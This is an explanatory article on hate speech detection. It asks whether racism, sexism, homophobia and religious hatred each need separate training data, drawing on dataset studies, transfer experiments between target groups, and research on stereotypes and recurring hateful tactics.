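# Whether racism, sexism and homophobia need separate training data in hate speech detection

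## What a hate speech detector learns, and what separate training data means

Hate speech detection is the use of software to find posts that attack people for who they are. Social media platforms use it to select posts for removal or human review, and researchers use it to measure how much abuse a site carries. Nearly all detectors learn from examples labelled by people, and a detector trained on racist posts often does poorly on sexist or homophobic ones. This raises the question of whether racism, sexism, homophobia and religious hatred each need their own training data.

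### What counts as hate speech

The United Nations' working definition of hate speech, given in *Understanding hate speech*, covers any communication that attacks or demeans a person or group because of religion, ethnicity, race, gender or another part of their identity. The UN notes that international human rights law has no universal definition. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collects 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots. Nearly all include four elements: a form of communication, a target, harmful content, and a link between the attack and a characteristic that members of the target's group share.

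A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation, for which a law or policy protects people from attack. Most laws and policies name the characteristics they cover. Offensive speech is rude or profane but does not attack people for a protected characteristic. (Melis and colleagues use "offensive language" more broadly, for a class that includes hate speech.) Implicit hate attacks people through stereotype, insinuation or irony, without slurs or open threats, and only some of the 20 definitions mention it.

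A hateful post's target group is the people it attacks, such as women, Muslims or gay people. Target groups that share a kind of characteristic form a category of hate, such as race or ethnicity, gender or sexuality, and religion. These categories can overlap. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) counted posts against Chinese women under both Asian people and women, and they kept Muslims and Arabs as one group because so many posts conflated the two.

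Datasets divide the same way. A general dataset contains labelled posts that researchers collected without choosing a target group in advance. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) describes one built from 80,000 tweets. A category-specific dataset covers one kind of hate. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes one for sexism, built from 20,000 comments on Reddit and Gab, an alternative social network that tolerates far-right speech.

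### How a detector is built

Hateful posts are rare, so a purely random sample would contain few examples to learn from. Founta and colleagues put abusive tweets at 0.1% to 3% of the total, depending on the kind of abuse. Starting from 32 million tweets posted in spring 2017, they drew seven-eighths of their dataset at random and filled the remaining eighth with tweets that contained an offensive word and had a strongly negative tone. Kirk and colleagues, who were looking for sexism, took half their comments from the Reddit forums of four men's communities, including incels and men's rights activists. Their six ways of selecting comments included lists of sexist words and scores from existing detectors.

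People then read each post and label it. Five paid online workers judged each tweet in the general dataset. For the sexism dataset, three annotators from a trained team of 19 women judged each comment, and experts settled disagreements; 24% of the comments were labelled sexist. The wording of the question affects the labels a good deal. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) built a detector of hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. In their first pilot, annotators answered a single question, and their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Agreement on a similar scale rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, which is still moderate.

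The next step is fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on labelled examples of one task. The model has already learned the general patterns of a language from a large body of text. For each post, it outputs a probability that the post is hateful, and the training program compares that output with the human label and slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Hakimi and colleagues trained each of four models on 3,800 human-labelled comments for up to ten passes, stopping early if the score on a small development set no longer improved.

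The model learns whatever features of the wording best predict the labels, because it isn't given a definition of hate. Those features can be narrower than the annotators intended. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "are parasites", which in real posts attacks immigrants much more often than women. A model may therefore learn that the phrase is dehumanising when a word for immigrants precedes it, and miss "[group] are parasites" when the group never appeared with that phrase in the training data.

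The last step is to test the model on held-out posts, which it did not see in training. Kirk and colleagues used 70% of their comments for training, 10% for development and 20%, or 4,000 comments, for the test. The test score predicts how well the model will do on future posts only if they resemble the dataset, and often they do not. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed experiments in which detectors lost more than 30 points out of 100 when researchers moved them from one Twitter dataset to another. Those models were older and smaller, but the flaw is in the test, so it would affect newer models too.

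Transfer is how well a detector trained on one kind of data works on another. Negative transfer is a loss of accuracy caused by adding training data of a different kind. Domain adaptation adjusts a detector to a new kind of text using unlabelled examples of that text, which are easy to collect. Kirk and colleagues released two million unlabelled Reddit and Gab comments with their dataset, and the best of their seven baseline systems was trained on those comments before any labelled data.

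### Precision, recall and F1

Take 100 posts, of which 30 are hateful. Detector A flags 30 posts and is right about 21 of them. Detector B flags only 10 and is right about 8. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them on a scale from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

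| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 21/30 = 0.70 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 21/30 = 0.70 | 8/30 = 0.27 |
| F1, hateful posts | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| F1, other posts | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Macro F1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Posts classified correctly | 82 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

When B flags a post, it is more likely to be right than the other detector, but it misses 22 of the 30 hateful posts, and the formula gives a low score when either of its two inputs is low. If the detectors were scored only on their share of correct decisions, they would be just six points apart.

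Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, here the hateful posts and the rest. Kirk and colleagues chose it because sexist comments make up only a quarter of their data. Yoder and colleagues report F1 on the hateful class alone. The two measures can differ widely for the same detector. One of the German models in the TikTok study, trained on the 3,800 human labels, had a macro F1 of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.57 on the hostile comments. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the measure is the same, and even then the test posts may differ.

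### Four meanings of "separate data"

Someone who holds that homophobia needs its own data may be asking for any of several things, and they differ greatly in cost.

The most demanding version is to train one detector per category, or even per target group. As an experiment, Yoder and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, separately for each of ten target groups and again for each of three categories. They included a group only if their source datasets yielded at least 900 hateful posts about it, and the training sets still ranged from 27,960 posts for women to 1,816 for Christians. A platform that worked this way would have to run every post through every detector and decide what to do when they disagreed.

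Researchers can also collect labelled data for every category and train one detector on all of it, but a comment labelled "not sexist" may still be hateful. Kirk and colleagues asked their annotators to mark comments that mainly abused a group other than women, and they marked 2,098 of the 15,146 comments labelled "not sexist". Merging this dataset with one on racism and treating "not sexist" as "not hateful" would train the detector to let some racist and antisemitic comments through.

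Requiring a minimum share for each group in a general dataset is a milder demand than requiring separate training data. Without such a minimum, the shares are very uneven. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaHate* that in HateXplain, a widely used set of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, the three most frequent groups account for 44.4% of the labelled examples and the ten least frequent for 2.7%. For their own training set, they had language models write posts about 34 groups, then selected up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts for each. The set has 67,452 examples, and its largest group is only about 1.17 times the size of its smallest.

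Finally, separate data can mean that only the test sets are separate. The developer trains on mixed data and reports a score for each group. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, this way on machine-written posts. Its overall F1 was 0.86, but scores by category ranged from 0.90 for religion to 0.78 for sexuality. Recall for sexuality was 0.73, so the classifier missed more than a quarter of the hateful posts in that category. Testing by group requires far less labelling than the other options, because test sets can be smaller than training sets. It can show where a classifier is weak, but not whether more data about that group would be the best fix.

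### Why the choice matters in practice

Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 comments, which covered one category of hate in one language on one platform. They also had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 label about 26,000 comments for $28. Detectors trained on GPT-5.2's labels beat those trained on 3,800 human-labeled comments for three of the four models they tried. This considerably weakens the cost objection to separate training data, though people still had to label the 1,200 comments used for development and testing.

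Labelling also exposes annotators to abuse, and every further dataset that relies on human labels means more people reading it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research linking constant exposure to hate speech with low self-esteem and symptoms of trauma, but notes that nobody had yet studied the effect on annotators. The precautions in *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) include regular breaks, meetings where annotators can bring up distress, and a limit of three hours' labelling a day.

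Some groups have little or no training data. Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, reviewed 492 datasets from papers published up to March 2022. Of these, 38% covered race, 35% gender, 32% religion and 22% sexuality. Few covered age, disability or social class, and 36% specified no target group. English accounted for 61% of the datasets. Researchers have been filling gaps since then. *AfriHate* (2025) added datasets in 15 African languages, with native speakers as annotators, and *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) presents 6,731 Arabic comments labelled for sexism. The Arabic project needed three native speakers for each dialect, which suggests how much the work grows when data must cover each category, language and dialect. Strictly requiring labelled examples for each kind of hate would leave hatred of old or disabled people largely undetected until someone funded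 the labelling.

### The four positions

Supporters of separate training data cite results like those of Yoder and colleagues. They argue that the words and stereotypes in hate speech differ so much between targeted groups that a detector needs labelled examples of each kind of hate.

Defenders of a single general detector reply that it can recognise a familiar attack on an unfamiliar group by learning the attack and the group as separate parts. Calabrese and colleagues try to make a detector learn them this way.

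The argument for pooling training data, which Zhang and colleagues support, is that a single model learns more about each group from labelled examples about many groups than from examples about that group alone.

Others would replace most labelled examples with written definitions that a language model applies directly. For example, in *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026), a model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post.

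## How hateful language differs by group, and the tactics that recur

How much training data two kinds of hate speech can share depends partly on how similar their language is. *Explain the Flag* (2026) divides hate speech into posts that use a term that is derogatory in itself, such as a slur, and posts that attack people for their identity without such a term. Slurs usually differ from group to group because most of them name a group. It is harder to predict whether other wording will differ. "[group] are disgusting" could be about any group, whereas a hostile remark about who may use which bathroom is usually about trans people.

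### The words that mark hate against each group

Yoder and colleagues looked for telltale words with the Sparse Additive Generative Model, or SAGE. It compares how often a word occurs in one part of a collection, here the posts attacking one target group, with how often it occurs in the collection as a whole. The probability of a word in posts about a group is modelled as

P(word | group) ∝ exp(m + d)

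where m is the logarithm of the word's overall frequency and d is the group's deviation from it. The words with the largest d are the most characteristic of hate against that group. A penalty holds d at zero unless the posts give good evidence of a difference, which keeps out most accidents of small numbers.

Suppose "oven" makes up 1 in every 10,000 words overall and 20 in every 10,000 words of posts attacking Jews. Its d for Jews would be about the natural logarithm of 20, or 3.0, before the penalty shrinks it. If "disgusting" makes up 5 in every 10,000 words no matter which group the posts attack, its d is zero for every group.

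Yoder and colleagues limited the vocabulary to the 3,000 most frequent words and listed the top ten for each of ten groups. Names for the group, many of them derogatory, fill most of each list. The list for Latino people contains almost nothing else. The remaining words are more informative:

- In posts against Jews they include "holocaust", "hitler", "gas" and "oven".
- Posts against Muslims and Arabs have "terrorist", "isis", "bomb" and "radical".
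- "Bathroom" is on the list for LGBTQ people, and "blm", for the Black Lives Matter movement, is on the one for Black people.
- For women, the list combines "feminist" and "feminism" with insults about sexual conduct.

The list for white people includes "redneck" and "trash", which are insults for poor white people, and a slur for white women who have relationships with Black men. Yoder and colleagues take this as a sign that hate against a powerful group tends to target its less powerful members.

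SAGE is built to find differences, so its lists leave out any word that is equally common in all hate speech, however important it is. It also analyzes each word separately, so it can't distinguish a threat that mentions gas from a joke or a denial that mentions it. The posts are all in English and mostly reflect North American and European societies. The lists are good evidence that hate speech against each group has some vocabulary of its own, but they can't show how much of the remaining language is shared.

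*Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) also used SAGE, on tweets in eight categories, including ethnicity, gender, religion and disability. It found very little overlap between the categories' top words. But about nine-tenths of the tweets came from a search for slurs and other hate terms already sorted into those categories, so the lists were bound to differ. Yoder and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because annotators decided which group each post attacked.

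### Where the differences come from

In *Hating who?*, a plain-language account of the same research, Yoder (2022) traces the words to stereotypes, histories of oppression and current disputes.

"Terrorist" comes from a stereotype. "Gas" and "oven" are ordinary words, but the history of the Nazi genocide makes them menacing in a post about Jews. "Bathroom" and "BLM" come from recent political arguments. This last kind of vocabulary can appear quickly. Calabrese and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which produced new forms of hate against Asian people that no earlier dataset could have contained.

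Hateful messages can also attack a group's history or identity. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025) sorts hateful messages into three themes: contempt for a group, calls for action against it, and attempts to belittle or deny its account of its own past or identity. Holocaust denial is an example of the third. Someone can express contempt for a group or call for action against it while knowing little about it, but denying its history requires referring to that history.

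*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) compares all-purpose test sentences with sentences about trans people. The all-purpose version is "[group] are disgusting", while the one about trans people calls them "confused individuals who need to accept their biological reality". Both are derogatory, but the second depends on a dispute about what gender is and would make no sense if it were about Muslims or Black people.

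Even within one kind of hate, the phrasing varies widely. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) found about 3,500 adjective-noun pairs that occurred almost exclusively in hate speech, most of them only once or twice. The pairs expressed a much smaller number of ideas. Racist pairs portrayed dark-skinned people as dangerous and savage, pairs about Islam portrayed Muslims as violent, misogynist and unclean, and political pairs portrayed left-wing voters as foolish and deceptive. A detector that had only memorised phrases would miss much of this hate speech, even if all its training data concerned the targeted group.

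Some kinds of hate may also rely on stereotypes more than others. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024) used language models to score comments for how stereotyped they were. Hateful comments scored higher than the rest, and among 433 hateful comments, those about race scored highest. The sample is small, and the paper limits the finding about race to how annotators perceive stereotypes.

### Racism, sexism and homophobia compared

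The social psychologists Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) proposed in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* that people judge a group on warmth (whether it seems to mean well) and competence (whether it seems able to carry out its intentions). On this theory, high-status groups look competent, and groups that seem to compete with one's own look cold. To compare stereotypes directly, the researchers asked 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts to rate how American society views 23 groups, on scales from 1 to 5.

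In the students' ratings, Jews, Asian people, feminists, businesswomen and Black professionals formed one cluster, averaging 4.04 for competence and 3.12 for warmth. Housewives, old people and blind people were in another, averaging 2.49 for competence and 3.62 for warmth. Poor Black people, poor white people and welfare recipients scored low on both. According to the model, people envy groups they see as competent but cold, pity those they see as warm but incompetent, and feel contempt for those they see as neither warm nor competent.

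These clusters cut across the categories of hate. The stereotype of Jews resembles that of feminists more than that of poor Black people, and women and Black people are each split between clusters. A dataset on racism may therefore mix posts that dismiss people as useless with posts that accuse them of scheming. I would be cautious about this evidence, since the ratings are more than twenty years old and record what about a hundred people in one state thought society believed. In Yoder and colleagues' transfer experiment, however, the similarities mostly followed the categories.

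Sexists expect different things of their targets than most racists do. Glick and Fiske (1996), in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, distinguished hostile sexism, which is open antipathy, from benevolent sexism, which feels positive to the man who holds it. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other. In *Hostile and benevolent sexism* (1997), the same psychologists compared the two forms on three themes: power (a desire to dominate women or to protect them), differences between the sexes (derogatory or idealised beliefs about women), and sexuality (hostility or a desire for intimacy).

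*Ambivalent Sexism and Religion* quotes statements used to measure these attitudes. A benevolent one is "Women should be cherished and protected by men," and a hostile one is that once a woman gets a man to commit, she usually tries to keep him on a tight leash. *The development of ambivalent sexism* attributes this mixture to men and women forming intimate relationships while men hold more power. A sexist man usually wants women in his life, but in a subordinate role. That fits the SAGE list for women, where the non-sexual words are about feminism. *Is sexism associated with the use of relational aggression by young adults?* notes that hostile sexism is often directed at women who challenge men's dominance.

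Racism has had a benevolent form too. Fiske and colleagues point out that defenders of slavery and colonial rule described non-white people as warm, simple people who needed guidance. Benevolent forms are awkward for dataset builders because they contain no insult and often sound kind. A definition of hate speech that requires an attack would exclude them, while a broad definition of sexism would include benevolent sexism.

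Homophobia borrows from beliefs about gender. Klysing, Lindqvist and Björklund (2021), in *Stereotype Content at the Intersection of Gender and Sexual Orientation*, asked 824 people in Sweden how society views one of eight groups. They used communion and agency, two scales that closely match warmth and competence:

| Group | Communion | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Women in general | 3.74 | 2.73 |
| Gay men | 3.43 | 2.83 |
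| Lesbian women | 3.04 | 3.58 |
| Men in general | 2.74 | 3.93 |

Gay men were rated more like women than like men, and lesbian women more like men than like women. The reversal was partial, and it doesn't hold everywhere. Klysing and colleagues cite studies that found gay men rated high on both scales in Norway and low on both in Mexico. Still, it is a reason to expect some common ground between sexism and homophobia, since both punish people who depart from what is expected of their sex.

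Dehumanisation, which means perceiving or treating people as less than human, occurs in racism, sexism and homophobia but takes different forms. Racists often compare people to animals. In *Not yet human* (2008), Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues showed that Americans implicitly associate Black people with apes, and that this association made participants more willing to endorse violence against Black suspects. Explicit comparisons also persist in some places. *Dismissals for Social Media Hate Speech in South Africa* found disparaging animal metaphors or images in 28 of 120 decisions about employees.

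Hateful language about gay people seems to rely mainly on disgust. In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) measured four signs of dehumanisation in *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015: negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust and comparison to vermin. Descriptions grew more humanising overall, but "homosexual" came to have much stronger dehumanising associations than "gay". Their examples of disgust include a 1995 report that Senator Jesse Helms wanted to cut spending on people with AIDS because of their "disgusting, revolting conduct". A newspaper quoting a hostile politician isn't itself hate speech, so the study is better evidence of the associations hateful writers can draw on than of what they write.

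Trans people face another form of dehumanisation. *Gender-Based Violence Against Trans\* Individuals* examined comments about the powerlifter Mary Gregory, in which people called her "it" and compared her to a carnival freak show. Dehumanisation of women in general is usually described as objectification. Mendelsohn and colleagues cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who counted the habitual neglect of a woman's experiences and feelings as one element of objectification. This kind of dehumanisation can occur without an animal metaphor or any particular word.

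### The tactics that recur

Hateful vocabulary differs by group, but many hateful sentences can target almost any group, so a detector could apply some of what it learns about one group to another. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had annotators invent posts that would fool a detector. In the second round, some annotators reused sentences of the form "[group] are [negative attribute]" and changed only the group, until the researchers banned the practice because it made the posts too easy to classify.

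Six tactics come up repeatedly. The examples are deliberately bare.

1. A dehumanising comparison likens people to animals, germs or objects: "[group] are vermin." Mendelsohn and colleagues note that propaganda used the vermin metaphor against Jews in Nazi Germany and against Tutsis in Rwanda. It presents people as a danger while denying that they think or feel.
2. A threat expresses an intention to harm people, or encourages others to do so: "Someone should shoot the next [group] who moves here."
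3. A derogatory generalisation attributes a bad quality to everyone in a group: "[group] are all liars."
4. An us-and-them contrast presents the group as outsiders whose interests oppose the writer's: "They will never be like us, so send them back."
5. Blame holds a group responsible for some misfortune: "[group] brought this disease here." Helms's remark about AIDS follows this pattern, and so do posts that blame Asian people for COVID-19.
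6. Praise of hateful acts or groups endorses violence or discrimination that others committed: "[hate group] had the right idea." This one need not mention the target group at all, and a reader has to know whom the hate group attacks.

The tactics overlap, and a post can combine several. Blame, for example, is often a derogatory generalisation that also holds the group responsible for a problem. Some tactics are much more common than others, at least in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset. Of the 15,065 hateful posts that annotators sorted by type, 66% were derogation, meaning open insults and attacks, and 23% were labelled animosity, meaning implicit abuse. Dehumanisation accounted for 6%, threats for 4% and support for hateful people or events for just over 1%. Annotators wrote these posts to be difficult, so the shares shouldn't be read as estimates for social media. They do suggest that a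 detector could be trained on thousands of hateful posts that include few examples of support for hateful people or events.

### Attacks on one person and attacks on a whole group

The language also depends on whether the writer is addressing one person or describing a group. ElSherief and colleagues compared 29,086 tweets attacking an individual with 2,543 attacking a group and 85,000 ordinary tweets. They scored the tweets with LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories.

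| LIWC score | Attacks on an individual | Attacks on a group | Ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 7.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Informality | 17.1 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Clout (confidence and dominance) | 70.7 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| Analytical thinking | 43.9 | 68.9 | 67.6 |

Attacks on individuals read like insults in a quarrel, while attacks on groups are calmer and more like argument, with an analytical score close to that of ordinary tweets. Attacks on groups use "they" nearly three times as often as "we", which fits the us-and-them contrast. They also contain more words about killing and more quantity words, such as "million" and "many".

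Some of this follows from how the researchers collected the tweets. For most of the attacks on individuals, they kept only tweets that contained a hate term, mentioned another user, used a word such as "you" and scored highly on an automatic test for toxicity. Tweets chosen this way were almost certain to be angry and informal. The finding that religion dominates attacks on groups is weaker still, because 1,651 of the 1,824 tweets about religion in the study came from one earlier dataset.

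Counting words about killing would also mix up threats of violence with accusations of it. One of the example tweets calls Muslims "a cult of murder and terrorism", which accuses them of violence but doesn't threaten them.

Insults to individuals are also difficult to sort by target group. Gender and disability terms account for nearly three-quarters of the attacks on individuals in *Hate Lingo*, but someone who uses a slur for disabled people in a quarrel may not know whether the other person is disabled. *Explain the Flag* counts such a term as derogatory even if the person it is aimed at doesn't belong to the group. Anyone sorting these posts by target group therefore has to decide whether the target is the person or the group the slur names. That decision affects how much "data about disabled people" the dataset appears to contain, and most of that data would teach a detector about a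 few slurs and very little about the stereotypes disabled people face.

### Which tactics attach to which groups

Any of the six tactics could be used against any group, but some are used mostly against particular groups. Calabrese and colleagues give the example of comparisons with terrorists, which mostly target Muslims. To break such links, they generated artificial posts that pair every tactic with every group. Stereotypes make other pairings unlikely. "Send them back" makes little sense as an attack on women, who belong to the writer's own community. Conspiracy theories are unlikely to target old people, whom Fiske and colleagues found to be seen as warm but incapable.

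Vidgen and colleagues labelled posts by both type of hate and target group, but published the totals for each separately. The pairings below are based on word lists, surveys and individual examples, and the right-hand column is partly inference.

| Tactic | Common pairings | Rare or uncertain pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising comparison | Black people and apes; Jews and vermin; immigrants and parasites | Women and parasites are a rarer pairing |
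| Threat | Jews, through references to gas and ovens | Uncertain for other groups, because counts of killing words include accusations |
| Derogatory generalisation | All groups, with different content: Muslims as terrorists, women as manipulative, trans people as confused | Women or gay people as terrorists: rare |
| Us-and-them contrast | Muslims, immigrants and refugees | Women: probably rare |
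| Blame | Jews for economic conspiracies; gay men for AIDS; Asian people for COVID-19 | Old and disabled people: probably rare |
| Praise of hateful acts or groups | Jews, through praise of Nazis; Black people, through praise of white supremacists | Women and disabled people: uncertain |

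## The case for separate training data for each kind of hate

Supporters of separate training data believe that hateful wording varies greatly with the group it targets. If they are right, a detector should do much worse on a group that is missing from its training data, and the same model should do much better once it is trained on examples about that group. Experiments have found both effects, although the drop in performance varies a great deal from one pair of groups to another.

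### Why early researchers chose one kind of hate

Warner and Hirschberg (2012), in *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web*, argued for separate training data for each kind of hate when hardly anyone had tried to detect hate speech automatically. Their data were comments that Yahoo had removed from its discussion groups and text from 452 web addresses supplied by the American Jewish Congress. Many of the websites were antisemitic but contained few openly derogatory terms. They carried essays written in a scientific style, which a filter for offensive words would have let through.

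Warner and Hirschberg concluded that hate speech relies on well-known stereotypes. "Each stereotype has a language all its own," they wrote. Hostility to Hispanic people might mention border crossings, anti-Black posts often mention unemployment or single parents, and antisemitic posts often mention money, banking and the media. None of these words is hateful in itself. The task therefore resembled word-sense disambiguation, which means working out which sense of an ambiguous word a writer intends. They called a language model for each stereotype "a necessary prerequisite for building a model for all hate speech", and began with antisemitism because its stereotypes are so familiar. (In 2012 a language model meant simple statistics about words.)

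For the experiment, three annotators labelled 1,000 paragraphs containing words related to Judaism or Israel, and about 9% were antisemitic. The best classifier used only 13 words and reached an F1 of 0.63, the same as the human annotators. The strongest sign of antisemitism was the word "television", because the paragraphs included many conspiracy theories about the media. The classifier treated "black" as the strongest sign that a paragraph was not antisemitic, but a detector of anti-Black hate could hardly treat that word as a sign of harmlessness.

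The score of 0.63 depends on labels that one of the researchers revised after reviewing the annotators' work and finding some that seemed inconsistent. On the original majority labels, no version of the classifier had an F1 above 0.14. Warner and Hirschberg also didn't test their classifier on hate against other groups, so the idea that each stereotype needs its own model was still a hypothesis.

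Researchers on misogyny had a more practical reason for a narrow focus. Anzovino, Fersini and Rosso (2018), in *Automatic Identification and Classification of Misogynistic Language on Twitter*, observed that most earlier work had looked at abuse in discussions of ethnicity, religion, gender identity and sexual orientation. They built a collection of misogynous tweets, which led to two shared tasks that year, in which teams competed to build the best system for the same data. Eleven teams from five countries entered the first, which used English and Spanish tweets (Fersini, Rosso and Anzovino, 2018, *Overview of the task on automatic misogyny identification at IberEval 2018*).

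The second covered Italian and English. *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* justifies the focus on women partly by a survey in which 11% of women and 5% of men reported online harassment because of their gender. It also points to the variety of misogyny, which it divides into five kinds:

- stereotyping and objectification
- claims that men are superior
- sexual harassment and threats of violence
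- "derailing", which means excusing the abuse of women or steering a conversation about it towards men's concerns
- general insults.

Claims of superiority have an obvious counterpart in racism. Derailing would be much harder to learn from racist posts.

The overview's first pair of examples shows the ambiguity that Warner and Hirschberg had in mind. Both tweets contain the same insult for women, but only the one that applies it to women in general counts as misogynous. The other aims it at a male footballer.

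Even with 4,000 dedicated training tweets per language, the best systems classified only 70% of the English test tweets correctly, compared with 84% of the Italian ones. Only 92 of the 1,785 misogynous tweets in the English training set were examples of derailing. A dataset about one kind of hate can therefore be as unbalanced internally as the general datasets that supporters of separate data criticise.

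Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Misogyny Detection in Twitter*, then tested transfer between these tweets and datasets on hate speech, sexism and offensive language. They concluded that misogyny is "quite a specific kind of abusive language" and that it also differs from sexism. The second conclusion is a problem for the idea of one dataset per category, because if misogyny and sexism each need their own data, it is hard to say where to stop dividing.

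### Ten detectors tested on ten groups

Misogyny and racism datasets usually come from different platforms and follow different labelling rules, and either difference could lower a classifier's score when the two are compared. Yoder and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding datasets about a single group and using four that cover many. One contains comments from news sites, and the others contain posts from social media and forums, including Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and Gab.

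For each of ten target groups, they took the same number of hateful posts from each source. They then added harmless posts that mentioned either that group or no target group, until 30% of every set was hateful. They used 60% of each set for training and 40% for testing. They trained DistilBERT five times on each group's training set and averaged the scores. The table shows the F1 scores on hateful posts for six of the ten groups.

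| Trained on posts about | Black people | Latino people | Jews | Muslims and Arabs | LGBTQ people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | **0.782** | 0.484 | 0.327 | 0.284 | 0.239 | 0.286 |
| Latino people | 0.394 | **0.682** | 0.355 | 0.301 | 0.241 | 0.232 |
| Jews | 0.212 | 0.183 | **0.799** | 0.255 | 0.177 | 0.143 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 0.386 | 0.408 | 0.573 | **0.770** | 0.280 | 0.301 |
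| LGBTQ people | 0.222 | 0.152 | 0.203 | 0.152 | **0.724** | 0.291 |
| Women | 0.485 | 0.362 | 0.450 | 0.424 | 0.573 | **0.701** |

The figures in bold are for detectors tested on the group they were trained on. Across all ten groups, 70 of the 90 pairings of a detector with a different group have an F1 below 0.40. A program that flagged every post would have a higher F1, 0.46, because its precision would be 0.30 and its recall 1.

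The lowest F1 score in the experiment is 0.143, for the detector trained on posts about Jews and tested on posts about women. Unless its choices were worse than random, it must have missed roughly nine in ten of the hateful posts. This kind of failure is hard for a platform to notice, because missed posts don't lead to complaints about wrongly removed comments. Lowering the probability threshold for flagging a post might recover some of them, but an F1 score at one threshold can't show how many.

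Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. The detector trained on posts about women scored 0.573 on posts about LGBTQ people, but the reverse score was only 0.291. Between Muslims and Jews the scores were 0.573 and 0.255. In both pairs the better detector had the larger training set, so quantity may be part of the reason. Yoder and colleagues doubt that it matters much, since results for groups with a lot of data sometimes resembled those for groups with little. The detector trained on posts about white people supports their view, since it scored 0.706 on its own group with only 2,328 training posts.

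The argument is weaker for men and Christians. On posts about men, the detector trained on such posts had an F1 of 0.472, while the one trained on posts about women scored 0.586. On posts about Christians, the detector trained on such posts scored 0.521, and the one trained on posts about Muslims and Arabs scored 0.515. Men and Christians had the two smallest training sets, with about 1,800 posts each. When a group has so little data, a large dataset about a related group can work as well or better.

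### Race, religion and gender

Yoder and colleagues used principal component analysis to see which groups resembled each other. The method reduced the ten-by-ten grid of scores to a two-dimensional map, on which groups with similar patterns of scores appeared close together. The groups formed three clusters, one for race and ethnicity, one for religion, and one for gender and sexuality.

They then combined the posts into three larger sets and repeated the test.

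| Trained on | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Gender or sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | **0.766** | 0.737 | 0.418 |
| Religion | 0.563 | **0.785** | 0.302 |
| Gender or sexuality | 0.481 | 0.484 | **0.709** |

Hate speech about gender and sexuality is distinct from the other kinds. A detector trained on religious hatred scored less than half as well on gender and sexuality as one trained on that category. Racism and religious hatred are much more alike. A detector trained on racism scored only about five points lower on religious hatred than one trained on religious hatred, although the loss in the other direction was about 20 points.

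Yoder and colleagues suggest that hateful writers do not clearly separate race from religion, since they conflate Muslims with Arabs and attack Jews both as a religion and as a race. The researchers also put posts that fitted two categories into both sets, so some of the good transfer from race to religion may come from training and testing on the same kind of post.

Given these results, three datasets, or even two, might be enough instead of ten, but only if each included many groups. On posts about Asian people, the detector trained on posts about Black people scored 0.395, while the one trained on posts about Asian people scored 0.715. A detector trained on a "racism" dataset of almost entirely anti-Black posts would therefore miss much anti-Asian hate.

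### The target's social power matters less

Hate speech can also be divided by how powerful the targeted group is. The philosopher Judith Butler and the linguist Robin Lakoff have argued that an attack on a powerful group is fundamentally different from an attack on a marginalised one, because it doesn't recall a history of violence and oppression. If a detector could detect that difference, posts attacking men or white people might need their own dataset, or might cause errors in a detector meant for sexism and racism.

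In one of two tests, Yoder and colleagues sorted target groups by their social power in North America and Europe, then trained one detector on hate against marginalised groups and another on hate against dominant groups. The first detector scored 0.728 on marginalised groups and 0.613 on dominant ones. The second scored only 0.579 on dominant groups, lower than the first. The comparison is uneven, because the marginalised set had 168,904 training posts and the dominant set had 7,952. Even so, the first detector's drop from 0.728 to 0.613 is much smaller than most of the drops between categories.

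In the second test, the researchers checked whether removing hate against dominant groups would make a dataset better. In each of seven datasets, they replaced those posts with others, keeping the size and the share of hateful posts the same. Removing *any* group makes the remaining posts more alike, which could raise the score by itself. As a control, they matched each dominant group with a group outside the dominant set that appeared about as often in the datasets, and removed that one instead.

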